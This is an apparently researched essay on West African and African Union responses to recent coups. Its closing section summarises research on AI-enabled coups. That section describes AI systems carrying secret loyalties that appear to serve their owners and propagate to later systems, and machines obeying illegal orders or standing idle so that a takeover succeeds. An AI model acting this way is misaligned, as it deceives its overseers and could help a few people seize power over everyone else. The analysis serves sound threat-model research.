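After Malian officers overthrew President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta in August 2020, ECOWAS closed its borders with Mali and stopped financial transfers. It lifted these measures in October, once the officers had made a retired colonel, Bah N'Daw, interim president. Colonel Assimi Goïta, who had led the coup, became vice-president. In May 2021 he arrested N'Daw and took the presidency. He promised to hold an election in February 2022, but as the date approached, his government proposed a transition of up to five years.

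ECOWAS leaders responded on 9 January 2022 by closing their land and air borders with Mali, freezing the state's accounts at the regional central bank (the BCEAO) and in commercial banks, cutting off loans from two regional development banks and recalling their ambassadors. They also stopped trade, except in staple foods, medicines, fuel and electricity. The exemptions spared civilians some hardship but also removed the threat of fuel shortages, which had been part of the pressure on Mali's previous junta in 2012.

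Mali could no longer use its frozen money or borrow on the regional bond market. By July it had missed more than $300 million in debt payments, but it kept paying soldiers and civil servants. On 14 January the junta called a rally in Bamako, where thousands denounced ECOWAS and France. In March the monetary union's court ordered a halt to the union's share of the sanctions, but the member governments kept them in place.

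Enforcement was uneven. Guinea's junta left its border with Mali open. Some states voiced reservations about the sanctions and cooperated more closely with the Malian authorities (Soumahoro, *Why aren't sanctions preventing coups in Africa?*, 2023). Algeria and Mauritania, also neighbours of Mali, did not belong to ECOWAS, so they had no duty to take part. In April 2023 the World Bank judged that Mali's economy had been "resilient" under the sanctions (News Express, *Coup aftermath leaves Niger Republic economy in tatters*, 2023).

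ECOWAS lifted the embargo on 3 July 2022, after Goïta's government adopted an electoral law and a two-year transition that would end with a presidential election in February 2024. The shorter transition was a real concession, since the junta had first proposed five years. But in September 2023 the junta postponed the election, and later gave Goïta a renewable five-year term.

Like Haiti's junta in 1993, Mali's junta got an embargo lifted by making a promise, which it then broke. ECOWAS did not reimpose the embargo. By September 2023 it was using the same measures against Niger, and Mali was helping Niger get around them.

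### Niger: a deadline before a plan

On 26 July 2023 General Abdourahamane Tchiani detained President Mohamed Bazoum in the presidential palace. Bazoum had been planning to replace him. The army command endorsed the coup the next day, saying it wanted to avoid a deadly clash within the forces. By the time ECOWAS leaders met on 30 July, the officers they hoped to influence had already backed the coup.

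In their *Final Communique* (2023) of 30 July, ECOWAS leaders gave Niger's junta one week to reinstate Bazoum and warned that their response to a refusal "may include the use of force". They told their military chiefs to meet immediately, which suggests they set the deadline before anyone had planned an operation.

ECOWAS immediately closed land and air borders with Niger, banned commercial flights, stopped all trade and financial transactions, and froze the assets of the state and its companies. It also halted utility services, which allowed Nigeria to cut off Niger's electricity. Travel bans and asset freezes covered the officers, their families and any civilian who joined their government. ECOWAS listed no exemption for food or medicine, though it had exempted both when it sanctioned Mali 18 months earlier.

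They also declared that they would recognise only Bazoum's official acts and would reject any resignation in his name. For the same reason, ECOWAS did not suspend Niger at first, as ISS's *Sanctions and suspensions not necessarily the solutions* points out. Suspension would have taken the country's seat from Bazoum's ministers, and his foreign minister used that seat at the next summit.

Opposition to an invasion grew during the week of the ultimatum. On 31 July the juntas in Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war against themselves. On 5 August Nigeria's Senate urged President Bola Tinubu, who chaired ECOWAS, to pursue diplomacy. He needed the Senate's consent to send troops into combat abroad. The deadline passed on 6 August, and four days later Tinubu admitted that the ultimatum "has not yielded the desired outcome", according to Deutsche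 Welle's *Niger*.

In ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2023) of 10 August, the bloc's leaders ordered their military chiefs to activate a standby force and deploy it in Niger, but also stressed that they would keep all options open for a peaceful resolution. An ECOWAS official later announced that the military chiefs had agreed on a date for the operation. He did not disclose it, and no invasion force gathered at the border.

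The leaders had also asked the African Union to endorse all their decisions. The AU's Peace and Security Council suspended Niger, but it only took note of the planned deployment and asked for a study of the deployment's economic, social and security effects. The Council had been more willing to support the use of force in The Gambia.

ECOWAS then lowered its demands. In December 2023 its leaders accepted that the soldiers had overthrown Bazoum and offered to ease the sanctions in return for a short transition. The junta, which had been asking for a three-year transition, gave them no timetable. On 28 January 2024 Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso announced that they were leaving ECOWAS.

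On 24 February ECOWAS reopened the borders and lifted the trade and financial sanctions without getting anything in return. The leaders again called for Bazoum's release, but their *Final Communique* (2024) referred to him as Niger's "former President".

### What the embargo did to Niger

Most of the figures below come from the World Bank's *Economic Update 2024* (2024). The rice price is from Firstpost's *Sanctions deepen economic misery in post coup Niger*, the budget figure from Africa Briefing's *Niger slashes 2023 budget by 40pc due to sanctions following military coup* (2023), and the aid total from The Citizen's *Coup aftermath leaves Niger economy in tatters* (2023).

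| | Before the coup, or expected for 2023 | After the coup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity from Nigeria | 71% of national consumption | None from 31 July 2023 |
| 25-kilo bag of imported rice | 11,500 CFA francs | 14,500 CFA francs |
| Average inflation | 1.2% in the first half of 2023 | 6.3% in the second half |
| Planned state spending | 3.29 trillion CFA francs | 1.98 trillion CFA francs |
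| Development aid | $625 million | $82 million received by early October |
| Economic growth | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Missed payments to bondholders | None | 314 billion CFA francs ($512 million) by 19 February 2024 |

Niger coped with the power cut better than one would expect from the 71 per cent share. In the western zone, which includes the capital, Niamey, local plants could produce about 169 megawatts against peak evening demand of 220. Plants in the centre and east could meet less than half of peak demand there. The state power company ran its diesel plants harder and opened a new solar plant. Niger produces and refines its own oil, so the diesel plants had fuel, and blackouts soon became much less frequent. The company paid more for this power than for Nigerian imports and absorbed the loss because the government kept tariffs unchanged.

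The financial freeze also failed to stop the government paying its soldiers and officials. The authorities collected taxes in cash, which kept the money out of their frozen accounts at the BCEAO, and they protected wages while cutting investment. The World Bank puts revenue in 2023 at about 10.5 per cent of GDP and current spending, which includes wages, at about 9.6 per cent. Those totals include the nearly seven months before the coup, so finances were probably tighter afterwards, but they suggest that the state could meet most of its running costs without borrowing.

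Defaulting also helped the government. Of the 314 billion francs it failed to pay, 300 billion was principal on old bonds, which governments usually repay by selling new ones. The sanctions stopped Niger from selling new bonds, but while it was in default it was not repaying the old ones either.

Civilians had fewer ways to protect themselves. "It is the people who have suffered, not the military who hold power," a former presidential adviser told Deutsche Welle. About 80 per cent of Niger's imports normally pass through the port of Cotonou in Benin, and medicines became scarce after Benin closed the border. Banks limited cash withdrawals. Niger's chamber of commerce found that more than 42,000 tonnes of goods were stuck in neighbouring countries in the first three months. Aid agencies struggled to bring in food, including special products for malnourished children. By late 2023 about 2.3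 million people lacked secure access to food, 13 per cent more than a year earlier.

The sanctions were only one cause of hardship in Niger. Millet already cost 12 per cent more than its seasonal average before the coup, and bad weather and insecurity cut the main cereal harvest by 12 per cent. Food smuggled from Nigeria and Benin kept markets stocked, though at higher prices. The World Bank estimates that extreme poverty stayed at 48.4 per cent in 2023, because farm output per person grew slightly while higher food prices mainly hurt people in towns. Total output per person fell by 1.7 per cent that year, far less than in Haiti under its embargo.

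Some of the hardship outlasted the embargo. In January 2025, shoppers in Niamey were still struggling to afford rice, according to Inquirer's *Inflation forces Nigeriens to adapt what they eat* (2025). The junta is partly to blame, because it kept the border with Benin closed after ECOWAS reopened it.

### Why the two juntas could hold out

Mali's 2012 coup makes a useful comparison, because ECOWAS used much the same financial measures then and the junta signed an agreement within days.

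| | Mali, 2012 | Mali, 2022 | Niger, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main demand | Civilian rule | An early election | The president's return |
| Time in power when the embargo began | 11 days | 17 months | 4 days |
| Army command | The coup-makers had overthrown it. | The junta ran it. | It backed the coup. |
| ECOWAS neighbours that refused to join | None | Guinea | Mali and Burkina Faso |
| Russian forces in the country | No | Yes | No |
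| Result | A handover | A promise, later broken | No concession |

ECOWAS threatened to use force in Niger, as it had in The Gambia, but Niger was a much harder target. It had about 30,000 soldiers and two allies who promised to fight beside them, so an invasion could have become a war among West African states. The junta also knew that the Nigerian Senate objected, and it had good reason to think ECOWAS was bluffing. This only partly explains why the pressure failed, because Captain Sanogo gave way in Mali in 2012 with no invasion force at his border, though his army, unlike Tchiani's, was divided.

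President Bazoum's captivity made a rescue in Niger far riskier. Aristide, Kabbah, Menezes and Barrow were all abroad when outsiders arranged their return, but Bazoum was held by the guard that had overthrown him. ECOWAS called his detention a hostage situation, and Western officials told reporters that the junta had threatened to kill him if foreign troops attacked. But Burkina Faso's presidential guard also held the country's president in 2015, and the regular army still forced the guard to give in. Captivity also cannot explain the failure in Mali, where ECOWAS was asking for an election rather than a president's return.

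The explanation that juntas helped one another evade sanctions fits both cases and has the best physical evidence. Of Niger's seven neighbours, only Nigeria and Benin closed their borders. Mali and Burkina Faso lifted their own bans on cereal exports to Niger, and soldiers from Burkina Faso and Niger escorted convoys along a road that traders had abandoned because of insurgents. Equipment for Niger's new oil pipeline, held up at the Benin border, eventually took this route too. Guinea had given Mali a similar way around sanctions in 2022. By leaving one junta in place, ECOWAS therefore made its next embargo easier to evade.

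The three governments formalized their alliance on 16 September 2023 by founding the Alliance of Sahel States. Its members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. They turned it into a confederation in July 2024 and have since created a joint military force.

The timing of foreign support suggests that new patrons helped Mali's junta withstand sanctions. Mercenaries from Russia's Wagner Group arrived in December 2021, weeks before the ECOWAS embargo, and in January 2022 Russia and China blocked a Security Council statement supporting the sanctions. In Niger, the most valuable help came too late to explain why the junta survived. Russian military instructors arrived in April 2024, two months after ECOWAS had lifted the sanctions. That month China also lent Niger $400 million at 7 per cent interest against future oil exports. The expectation of such help may have encouraged the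 junta, but during the embargo Niger relied mainly on its neighbours, its oil and its decision to stop paying creditors.

**Public support.** Crowds in Bamako and Niamey cheered the juntas and denounced ECOWAS. The juntas encouraged these rallies, so surveys are a better guide to public opinion. Yekple and Mitkov report that in polls by Afrobarometer, an African survey network, 66 per cent of respondents rejected military rule, but 54 per cent would support a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power. Mali and Guinea are among the countries where more than half would support a takeover in that case.

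The same surveys show much less support for the juntas staying in power than for their initial takeovers. In 22 countries with more recent data, a large majority of those who would accept a takeover also wanted the soldiers to hand power back to elected civilians. The juntas have since made it hard for citizens to hold them to this by banning protests and jailing critics.

Soumahoro argues that the damage sanctions did to livelihoods turned people against ECOWAS and led them to support the coup-makers out of nationalism. That is plausible, but Afrobarometer's questions did not mention sanctions, so its results cannot show how much support the embargoes added. Civilian suffering might have mattered less if the sanctions had also threatened the army's pay. In Niger, they emptied the investment budget and raised the price of rice, but soldiers were still paid.

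Pressure failed mainly because the armies stayed united and some borders stayed open, so neither junta had to fear a split in the ranks or a complete blockade. In Niger, a president held abroad or a better-prepared force might have changed the result, but only if ECOWAS had acted before the army command made its choice on the second day.

### The price for West Africa

The three states' withdrawal took effect on 29 January 2025, after the one-year notice period in the ECOWAS treaty, and reduced the bloc from 15 members to 12. By the World Bank's figures, the departing countries had about 17 per cent of the bloc's population and 8 per cent of its economic output. Much of the region's insurgent violence also takes place there, so ECOWAS lost formal ties with the governments whose cooperation it most needed on security.

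ECOWAS tried unsuccessfully to keep Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso from leaving the bloc. The president of its commission said it was lifting the sanctions on Niger "on purely humanitarian grounds", but JURIST's *ECOWAS lifts sanction on Niger to prevent its exit from the bloc* (2024) described the move as an attempt to keep Niger in. The timing supports JURIST's account, since ECOWAS held the summit four weeks after the three governments announced their withdrawal and also used it to urge them to reconsider.

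ECOWAS also lost much of its leverage when the three states withdrew. It can no longer suspend them or hold them to its rule against soldiers standing for office. They stayed in the monetary union, so the BCEAO could in principle freeze their accounts again. But they make up three of the union's eight members, now belong to the same defence pact, and could leave the currency together.

Businesses in the countries that imposed the sanctions also lost money. Nigeria lost a large electricity customer during the embargo, and Cotonou's port lost much of its transit trade. Investors in the regional bond market waited until April 2024 for Niger to agree to refinance the principal it owed with new bonds. Benin's dispute with Niger lasted longer. Benin stopped tankers from loading Niger's oil until Niger reopened the land border, and Niger responded in June 2024 by temporarily closing the pipeline.

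### Tchiani and Bazoum in 2026

Tchiani's government has dissolved every political party and published no plan for elections, according to Human Rights Watch's *Niger* (2026). His main challenge now comes from within the army. After loyalists and Russian troops put down the mutiny of August 2026, he dismissed the army chief, General Moussa Salaou Barmou, whom he had appointed after the coup. Barmou was reportedly under house arrest by mid-September, according to Deutsche Welle's *Niger* (2026). *Niger's Junta Names New Police Chief* (Santos, 2026) reports that the government also replaced the head of the police in November.

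The alliance that helped Niger through the embargo is still in place. Goïta visited Niamey on 5 November, and he and Tiani praised their joint force's record against insurgents, according to Sahel Intelligence's *Niger-Mali : Tiani et Goïta réaffirment leur engagement à renforcer la coopération* (2026). Three weeks later, gunmen killed 13 members of Niger's National Guard at an outpost in the west. Analysts cited in the Associated Press' *Armed Group Kills 13 Soldiers in Western Niger Attack, Defense Ministry Says* (2026) say security has worsened since the coup.

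Bazoum and his wife, Hadiza, are still held in a wing of the presidential palace. The junta accused him of treason within months of the coup but has never opened a formal case, according to Africanews' *Niger : les avocats du président déchu Bazoum réclament sa libération immédiate* (2026). Togo and Morocco both tried and failed to negotiate his release. A United Nations panel has found his detention arbitrary.

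Bazoum never resigned, but his elected term ended on 2 April 2026, as allAfrica's *Niger* (2026) noted. That settled the question of restoring him in the junta's favour, as the end of the ousted president's term had done in Honduras. Foreign governments now ask only for his release. France and Canada did so at a United Nations review in Geneva in September, and Niger flatly refused. An editorial in a Nigerien newspaper, Enquêteur Niger's *Le piège Bazoum* (2026), called him a poisoned trophy whom the junta can neither put on trial nor release.

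## 2025 to 2026: Benin's coup is defeated and Guinea-Bissau's is not

ECOWAS faced two more coups at the end of 2025, 11 days apart. On 26 November, three days after an election, officers in Guinea-Bissau arrested President Umaro Sissoco Embaló. The officers were still in power a year later, when they extended their rule by two years. On 7 December, mutineers in Benin attacked the home of President Patrice Talon and announced on television that they had removed him, but he was still in office that evening.

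### Benin, hour by hour

The fullest account is a report that Benin's cabinet issued the next day, which Salifu (2025) quotes at length in *REVEALED*. The table mostly follows this report, though a government that has just survived a coup will tend to flatter its own troops, and other accounts differ on some of the times.

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| About 2 a.m. | Soldiers from the Togbin base in Cotonou, the seat of government, attack the home of General Bertin Bada, head of the president's military office. He escapes, but they fatally wound his wife. |
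| After 2 a.m. | The army command asks the Togbin base to help Bada, unaware that the attackers came from there. The base is slow to react, so the command sends its commander, Colonel Faïzou Gomina, and the mutineers take him hostage. They also kidnap the army's chief of staff, General Abou Issa, at the second attempt. |
| About 5 a.m. | The mutineers attack Talon's residence. The Republican Guard is waiting for them and drives them off. |
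| Morning | They seize the national television station and announce that Talon has fallen. The signal goes dead, and loyal troops retake the station. |
| 11:09 a.m. | The interior minister says that the army has foiled the coup. |
| Later that day | The remaining mutineers hold out at Togbin with armoured vehicles, and loyal troops surround the base. |
| Towards evening | Nigerian aircraft strike the base and disable some of the vehicles. The last mutineers flee. |
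| 7:37 p.m. | ECOWAS announces a force from Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana and Sierra Leone. |
| Night | Nigerian and Ivorian soldiers arrive. |
| Early on 8 December | Issa and Gomina go free in Tchaourou, more than 350 kilometres away. |

Before attacking the president, the mutineers tried to seize the people who could organise a defence, and they caught two of them. But if the cabinet's times are right, the raid on Bada's home gave the command about three hours' warning, which the Guard used. Vanguard's *Calm returns to Cotonou with Beninese coup plotters on the run* (2025) reports that a source close to Talon told the news agency AFP that the president was never in danger and had quickly mobilised loyal troops against a group that controlled only the television station.

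### What Nigeria and France added

Benin made two requests to Nigeria, according to a Nigerian presidency statement described in *Democracy Survives* (Oso, Nnorom and colleagues, 2025). The first was for immediate air support, and the second was for aircraft to carry out surveillance and rapid strikes under Beninese coordination. Benin also asked for ground troops, but only for missions that its own commanders approved.

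The two governments disagree about how much this help mattered. The Nigerian presidency said its jets helped dislodge the plotters from both the television station and the camp. Benin's cabinet said its own soldiers retook the station, and it mentioned Nigerian strikes only at Togbin. Benin's foreign minister, Olushegun Adjadi Bakari, said the coup "was already a failure" when his government called for help, according to SpaceWar's *200 W.African troops aiding Benin in post-coup 'clean-up'* (2025). He put the attack on the residence at 3 a.m. and other accounts put it as late as 7:15, but in every account the Guard had won hours before the evening strikes.

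Both governments wanted credit, but the sequence of events favours Benin's version, because Beninese soldiers had already saved the presidency when foreign forces intervened. Those forces probably did shorten the siege, and the strikes solved a real problem. Togbin is in a residential district, where a ground assault could have killed many civilians, and Bakari said the government feared that the mutineers would break out in their armoured vehicles and take the airport. Nigerian jets overhead may also have discouraged other units from joining the mutiny, though none of these accounts names a unit that was wavering.

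Nigeria moved quickly partly because Benin's sitting president had invited it. Its Senate approved the deployment on 9 December, two days after the aircraft went in. In 2023, the Senate had instead urged diplomacy over Niger before any troops moved. Four days after the coup, only about 200 Nigerian and Ivorian soldiers were in Benin.

France provided surveillance, observation and logistical support, according to Modern Ghana's *France backs Benin after foiled coup as Ecowas warns of rising instability*. The commander of Benin's Republican Guard said French special forces had also come. Aurélien Saintoul, a left-wing member of the French parliament, demanded to know the legal basis for the intervention. In *Intervention française au Bénin*, he pointed out that the French constitution requires the government to inform parliament of a foreign intervention within three days, and that a 1975 military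 agreement with Benin bars French soldiers from operations to restore order.

Benin's government had been narrowing political competition before the coup. The mutineers cited insecurity in the north and the exclusion of opposition candidates, according to International IDEA's *Benin* (2025). The electoral commission had rejected the presidential candidate of the main opposition party, Les Démocrates, for having too few sponsors. Thomas Boni Yayi, the party's leader and a former president, condemned the coup anyway. The authorities later arrested his son and another opposition politician in connection with it. Talon stepped down at the end of his second term, but his finance minister, Romuald Wadagni, won the April 2026 election with 94 per cent of the vote against a single opponent.

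Two days after the coup, Omar Touray, the president of the ECOWAS Commission, warned of a "growing erosion of electoral inclusiveness" in several member states. ECOWAS had sent soldiers to protect an elected president but had no comparable response to the exclusion of his opponents. Critics of the African Union's rules complain about the same imbalance.

### Guinea-Bissau: suspended, threatened and then offered help

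In Guinea-Bissau, both Embaló and his main challenger, Fernando Dias, claimed to have won the election of 23 November. On the 26th, the day before the electoral commission was to announce the result, gunfire broke out near the presidential palace and the commission's offices. Embaló told the magazine Jeune Afrique that officers had arrested him at about 1 p.m. A group calling itself the High Military Command declared "total control", halted the election and closed the borders. The next day it installed the army's chief of staff, General Horta Inta-a, as president for a one-year transition.

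ECOWAS suspended Guinea-Bissau on 27 November, and the African Union did so a day later. An ECOWAS mission led by the bloc's chairman, President Julius Maada Bio of Sierra Leone, left Bissau on 1 December without an agreement, according to USAfrica's *ECOWAS fails to reach deal with Guinea-Bissau military leaders* (2025). Dias had taken refuge in the Nigerian embassy, and Nigeria's president asked the ECOWAS stabilisation force in the country to protect him.

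On 2 December Guinea-Bissau's electoral commission said it could not publish a result. Armed men in balaclavas had taken its staff's computers and destroyed the tally sheets from everywhere except the capital. Nobody could now prove who had won, so other governments could not insist on seating a known winner, as they had in The Gambia.

ECOWAS leaders met in Abuja on 14 December. They rejected the junta's transition plan, called for a short and inclusive transition and the release of political detainees, and threatened targeted sanctions against anyone who obstructed it, according to The Straits Times' *West African bloc rejects Guinea-Bissau's military transition plan*. The junta made some concessions at the end of January, letting Dias leave the embassy and moving another opposition leader, Domingos Simões Pereira, from detention to house arrest. But it kept to its own timetable and set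 elections for 6 December 2026, saying all the conditions for a free and fair vote had been met.

In August 2026 voters approved a constitutional change that gave the president more powers. In October the prime minister said the country was not ready for elections after all. On the first anniversary of the coup, Inta-a postponed the elections to 26 November 2028. In his decree, he said the technical, material and financial conditions for credible elections were missing, according to La Nación's *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026).

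This was close to the obstruction that ECOWAS had threatened to punish. In a communiqué the next day, the bloc expressed "profound concern" at a "unilateral decision". It noted the junta's reasons and offered to help with the shortages, but asked the junta to reconsider and to agree a realistic timetable with Senegal, the appointed mediator, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Guinée-Bissau : la CEDEAO demande de revoir la transition prolongée* (2026). KOACI's *Guinée-Bissau : La CEDEAO hausse le ton après le prolongement du pouvoir militaire* (2026) adds that ECOWAS planned to continue its diplomacy with the African Union and the United Nations.

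Suspension appears to be the only penalty ECOWAS imposed in the first year. There is no sign of the targeted sanctions it had threatened, and neither account of the communiqué mentions any sanctions, new or existing. ECOWAS might have secretly banned a few officers from travel, but a secret ban would do little to deter anyone else.

ECOWAS could have done more. Guinea-Bissau uses the West African CFA franc, so the regional central bank could in principle have frozen the government's accounts, as it did Mali's in 2012. West African leaders had reason to be cautious, since three members had left the bloc after its last embargoes and another embargo might have pushed out a fourth. But officers in other countries will have noticed that ECOWAS threatened sanctions in December and offered technical help the following November.

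### Did Embaló arrange the coup?

Dias, the Popular Front (a civil society coalition) and Senegal's prime minister, Ousmane Sonko, all said the coup was staged. Goodluck Jonathan, a former Nigerian president who was in the country to observe the election, agreed and called the takeover a "ceremonial coup". According to the Popular Front, Embaló feared defeat and had the army stop the count so that he could stand again in a new election.

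Their evidence is circumstantial, but there is a good deal of it:

- The soldiers acted the day before the result was due, and armed men then destroyed most of the tallies.
- Embaló announced his own overthrow before the officers did.
- By his own account nobody used force when arresting him, and he was in Senegal by the following evening.
- The officer who announced the takeover ran the president's own military office.
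- The junta chose Ilídio Vieira Té, Embaló's finance minister and campaign director, as prime minister.

The officers said they had uncovered a plot by politicians and a drug lord to manipulate the election results. They also detained Embaló's interior minister and the head of the armed forces, which would be odd if the two had helped stage the coup, though the detentions could have been staged too.

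Later events count against the simplest version of the theory, in which the army was holding power for Embaló. In that case, it should have held a new election soon and let him run. Instead, he moved on to the Republic of the Congo, and the officers put off the vote until 2028. The public evidence does not settle whether he arranged a coup and then lost control of it, or whether the officers stopped the count for their own reasons and kept a few of his allies who knew how to run the treasury.

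The dispute over whether Embaló planned the takeover made it harder to choose a remedy. If he did, it began as a self-coup, and returning him to office would have rewarded him for it. ECOWAS asked for a short transition instead, which avoided that problem but left the officers in charge of the timetable. If the accusation was true, publishing whatever results survived would have been a better demand, but the raid on the election commission had made it much harder to meet.

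### Do the first hours decide?

The two coups seem to support the view that a coup's first hours decide whether it succeeds. Benin's plotters tried and failed to capture the president before dawn, and they were defeated by nightfall. Guinea-Bissau's officers had detained the president by early afternoon, and diplomacy over the following year did not remove them.

The view is that an army usually decides within a day whether to obey the new rulers, and that foreigners must act within those hours to make a difference. Both coups fit the first claim, as does Niger's, where the army command backed the coup on the second day. They support the second claim much less, because Benin's loyal troops had already beaten the main attack before the Nigerian strikes, and no foreign government tried to remove Guinea-Bissau's officers by force. Late interventions in Haiti and Sierra Leone restored the ousted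 governments, contrary to the second claim, though both took large forces.

The two countries also differed in ways that have nothing to do with speed.

| | Benin | Guinea-Bissau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who led the coup | A lieutenant colonel, with soldiers from one base | Senior officers, including the army's chief of staff |
| The president | Free and able to ask for help | Under arrest, then abroad |
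| His claim to office | Undisputed until his term ended in 2026 | Clouded by an election with no published result |
| The opposition | Condemned the coup | Accused the president of staging it |
| Most interested neighbour | Nigeria, which wanted the president to survive | Senegal, whose prime minister called the coup a sham |
| Earlier coups | None since the multiparty election of 1991 | Eight coups or attempts since 1974 |

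Any of these could explain much of the difference, and two cases are too few to tell their effects apart. The split in the army looks most important to me, because it also distinguished the quick reversals of 2003 to 2015 from the failures. Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri, who led the coup in Benin, never won over the high command. In Guinea-Bissau an army chief became president, and foreign governments would have had to fight his soldiers or persuade them to abandon him.

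The table also helps explain why Nigeria acted in Benin and not in Guinea-Bissau. Oluwole Ojewale of the Institute for Security Studies told the Associated Press that "Nigeria cannot afford to be encircled by hostile governments" (Ford 2025, *Benin*). Niger, to Nigeria's north, already had a junta, and Benin borders Nigeria to the west, while Guinea-Bissau is far away. Having troops within reach was not enough by itself, since ECOWAS already had a force in Guinea-Bissau and Nigeria asked it to guard one politician.

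Ojewale called Benin's coup "one too many", and West African leaders may also have acted faster and more firmly there because they had just watched Guinea-Bissau's officers succeed.

A better test of whether early foreign help works would be a coup in which foreign troops arrived within hours even though the local army had already joined the plotters. Governments have good reason to avoid such an operation, so the evidence for early help will continue to come mostly from places where local soldiers were resisting anyway.

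### Madagascar: a court endorses the colonel

A month before the coup in Guinea-Bissau, the African Union and the regional bloc for Southern Africa disagreed on whether to punish a takeover in Madagascar. After weeks of youth-led protests there over hardship and bad government, an elite army unit called CAPSAT sided with the protesters in October 2025, and President Andry Rajoelina fled. The High Constitutional Court declared the presidency vacant and gave its powers to Colonel Michael Randrianirina, who took the oath in a formal judicial ceremony.

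The African Union's Peace and Security Council condemned the change of government in Madagascar as unconstitutional and suspended the country. The Southern African Development Community (SADC), the regional bloc, declined to do so. Saeed and Weldemariam take the disagreement as evidence that the distinction between lawful and unlawful changes of power breaks down "at the level of classification itself".

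That seems too strong. Parliament had voted to impeach Rajoelina, and a court may declare an office vacant when its holder has fled. It is much harder to explain why the office should then go to the colonel whose unit had just changed sides. The African Union could reasonably treat the court's order as ratifying the soldiers' action. The Union had been more lenient towards Zimbabwe in 2017, when a civilian took over, and the difference fits Hosoi's finding that it mainly enforces civilian control.

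The harder problem in Madagascar was deciding what the suspension should achieve. Restoring Rajoelina would have meant returning a president whom protesters had helped to drive out, and they had welcomed the army's intervention. Demanding early elections without Randrianirina would have had a clearer purpose. But SADC's refusal to suspend Madagascar weakened any such demand, because the country kept its seat among the governments it deals with most closely.

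### Gabon and Guinea: readmission under the coup leader

The African Union lifted the suspensions of Gabon and Guinea after each country's coup leader organised a presidential election and won it by a wide margin. Both men stood even though the Union's 2007 Charter bans coup leaders from doing so, and the Union treated the votes as the return of constitutional order. It readmitted Gabon in 2025 under General Brice Oligui Nguema. In Guinea, Mamady Doumbouya held a constitutional referendum in September 2025 and the presidential election that December, and took office on 17 January 2026. Five days later, as Saeed and Weldemariam recount, the Peace and Security Council welcomed the transition, congratulated him and lifted the suspension.

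Guinea-Bissau's junta announced its first election date on the same day, 22 January. Its officers could see that neighbouring Guinea had regained full membership without its general giving up power.

Critics have a strong case that such readmissions deprive the rule of its force. A suspension that ends when the coup leader wins an election only keeps his government out of meetings for some years. Guinea's suspension lasted about four years and four months, during which Doumbouya controlled the army, the budget and the preparations for the vote. Officers planning a coup can then expect both to keep power and to regain recognition. Readmission also makes other suspensions look arbitrary. The Union had suspended Guinea-Bissau less than two months before it congratulated Doumbouya.

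The case for readmission is that indefinite suspension achieves little. A coup leader who has won an election is unlikely to resign to recover a seat at the African Union, and keeping his country out deprives the Union of contact with him and gives him no reason to do what it wants. After Sudan's 2021 coup turned into a war between the generals, suspension made it harder for the Union to deal directly with the people who would have to agree to any settlement. It turned to indirect contacts and technical meetings, and so worked with a government it refused to recognise. ECOWAS faces a similar problem with Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso, which have left the bloc, and in December 2025 Touray was urging talks with them on security.

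Guinea-Bissau provides some evidence for leniency in enforcing the ban on coup leaders standing for election. Its transitional charter, published in December 2025, bars both Inta-a and his prime minister from future elections, much as the African Union's rules require. They then postponed the elections by two years, whereas Nguema and Doumbouya, who were able to stand, did hold elections. Officers who must leave office after a vote have a reason to delay it, so strict enforcement of the ban may prolong military rule instead of restoring civilian government. But three cases are limited evidence, and a shortage of money may really have caused the delay in Bissau. The junta could also rewrite its own charter, so the ban may not last until 2028.

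I find the argument for keeping contact persuasive, but it does not justify everything the Union did in Guinea. The Council could have resumed working relations with Doumbouya without congratulating him or describing his election as a restoration of constitutional order. It could also have announced, before candidates registered, that it would not lift the suspension if he won, as it had given Yahya Jammeh notice before it stopped recognising him. Saeed and Weldemariam want the Union to judge transitions by several criteria, including inclusion, civilian control and guarantees against military entrenchment. These aims are sensible, but it is much easier to check whether a coup leader was on the ballot, and a test with so many criteria would give the Council more ways to excuse one it had already decided to accept.

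## Whether pressure would still work on a power grab backed by advanced AI

Niger's officers could withstand an embargo because their army supported them, while Yahya Jammeh left The Gambia once his army would not fight for him. Advanced AI might let a ruler manage without most soldiers and officials, the people whose refusal to cooperate has made coups fail. Nobody has yet seized a state this way, so any judgement on whether sanctions or threats would still work rests on argument and on comparison with ordinary coups.

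### Who might seize power with AI, and how

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case for taking the danger seriously in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group in Oxford. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt one, and that it could happen even in established democracies, where ordinary coups are very rare.

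In an interview on episode 46 of the AXRP podcast, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a coup gets the help it needs. Soldiers dread fighting one another, so most try to end up on the winning side. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that the army is with them, hoping each unit will believe the others have already joined. A small part of an army can win this way. But the new rulers then need the rest of society to cooperate, and Davidson mentions a junta in Ghana that handed power back amid widespread discontent.

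Forethought describes three developments that could reduce the need for cooperation:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey them alone.
- Someone, most likely a company executive, could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve their owners while working for him. Those systems could then build the same loyalty into the next generation.
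- A handful of people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at weapons research, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

Forethought estimates that if AI systems become as efficient as the human brain, a leading company could run one to ten billion copies by 2030, each working five times as many hours as a person. The group sees five main routes from such a workforce to power.

| Route | Who might take it | What has to exist first |
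| --- | --- | --- |
| Military machines obey one leader, even when his orders are illegal. | A head of state or senior officer | Autonomous machines across much of the army |
| Military machines have a secret loyalty. | Most likely a company executive | The same machines, and a loyalty that auditors miss |
| A small group hacks the army's machines. | Anyone with far better cyber tools than the defenders | The same machines, probably with shared weaknesses |
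| A small group secretly builds its own force. | A company executive, head of state or senior officer | AI that can design and make weapons without human workers |
| AI helps with an ordinary coup or a gradual self-coup. | A head of state or group of officers | Much better AI than opponents have |

A coup would not require a fully automated army, since ordinary coups have succeeded with a few battalions. Davidson told AXRP that control of a tenth of the machines might be enough if the other nine tenths did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Their inaction would leave the plotters' machines unopposed, even though inaction sounds like a safe default for a weapon.

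### How far the systems of 2026 have come

All this assumes that AI can outperform the best human experts at the tasks that matter for seizing power, and that robots can replace soldiers and manual workers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that such abilities were far beyond existing systems.

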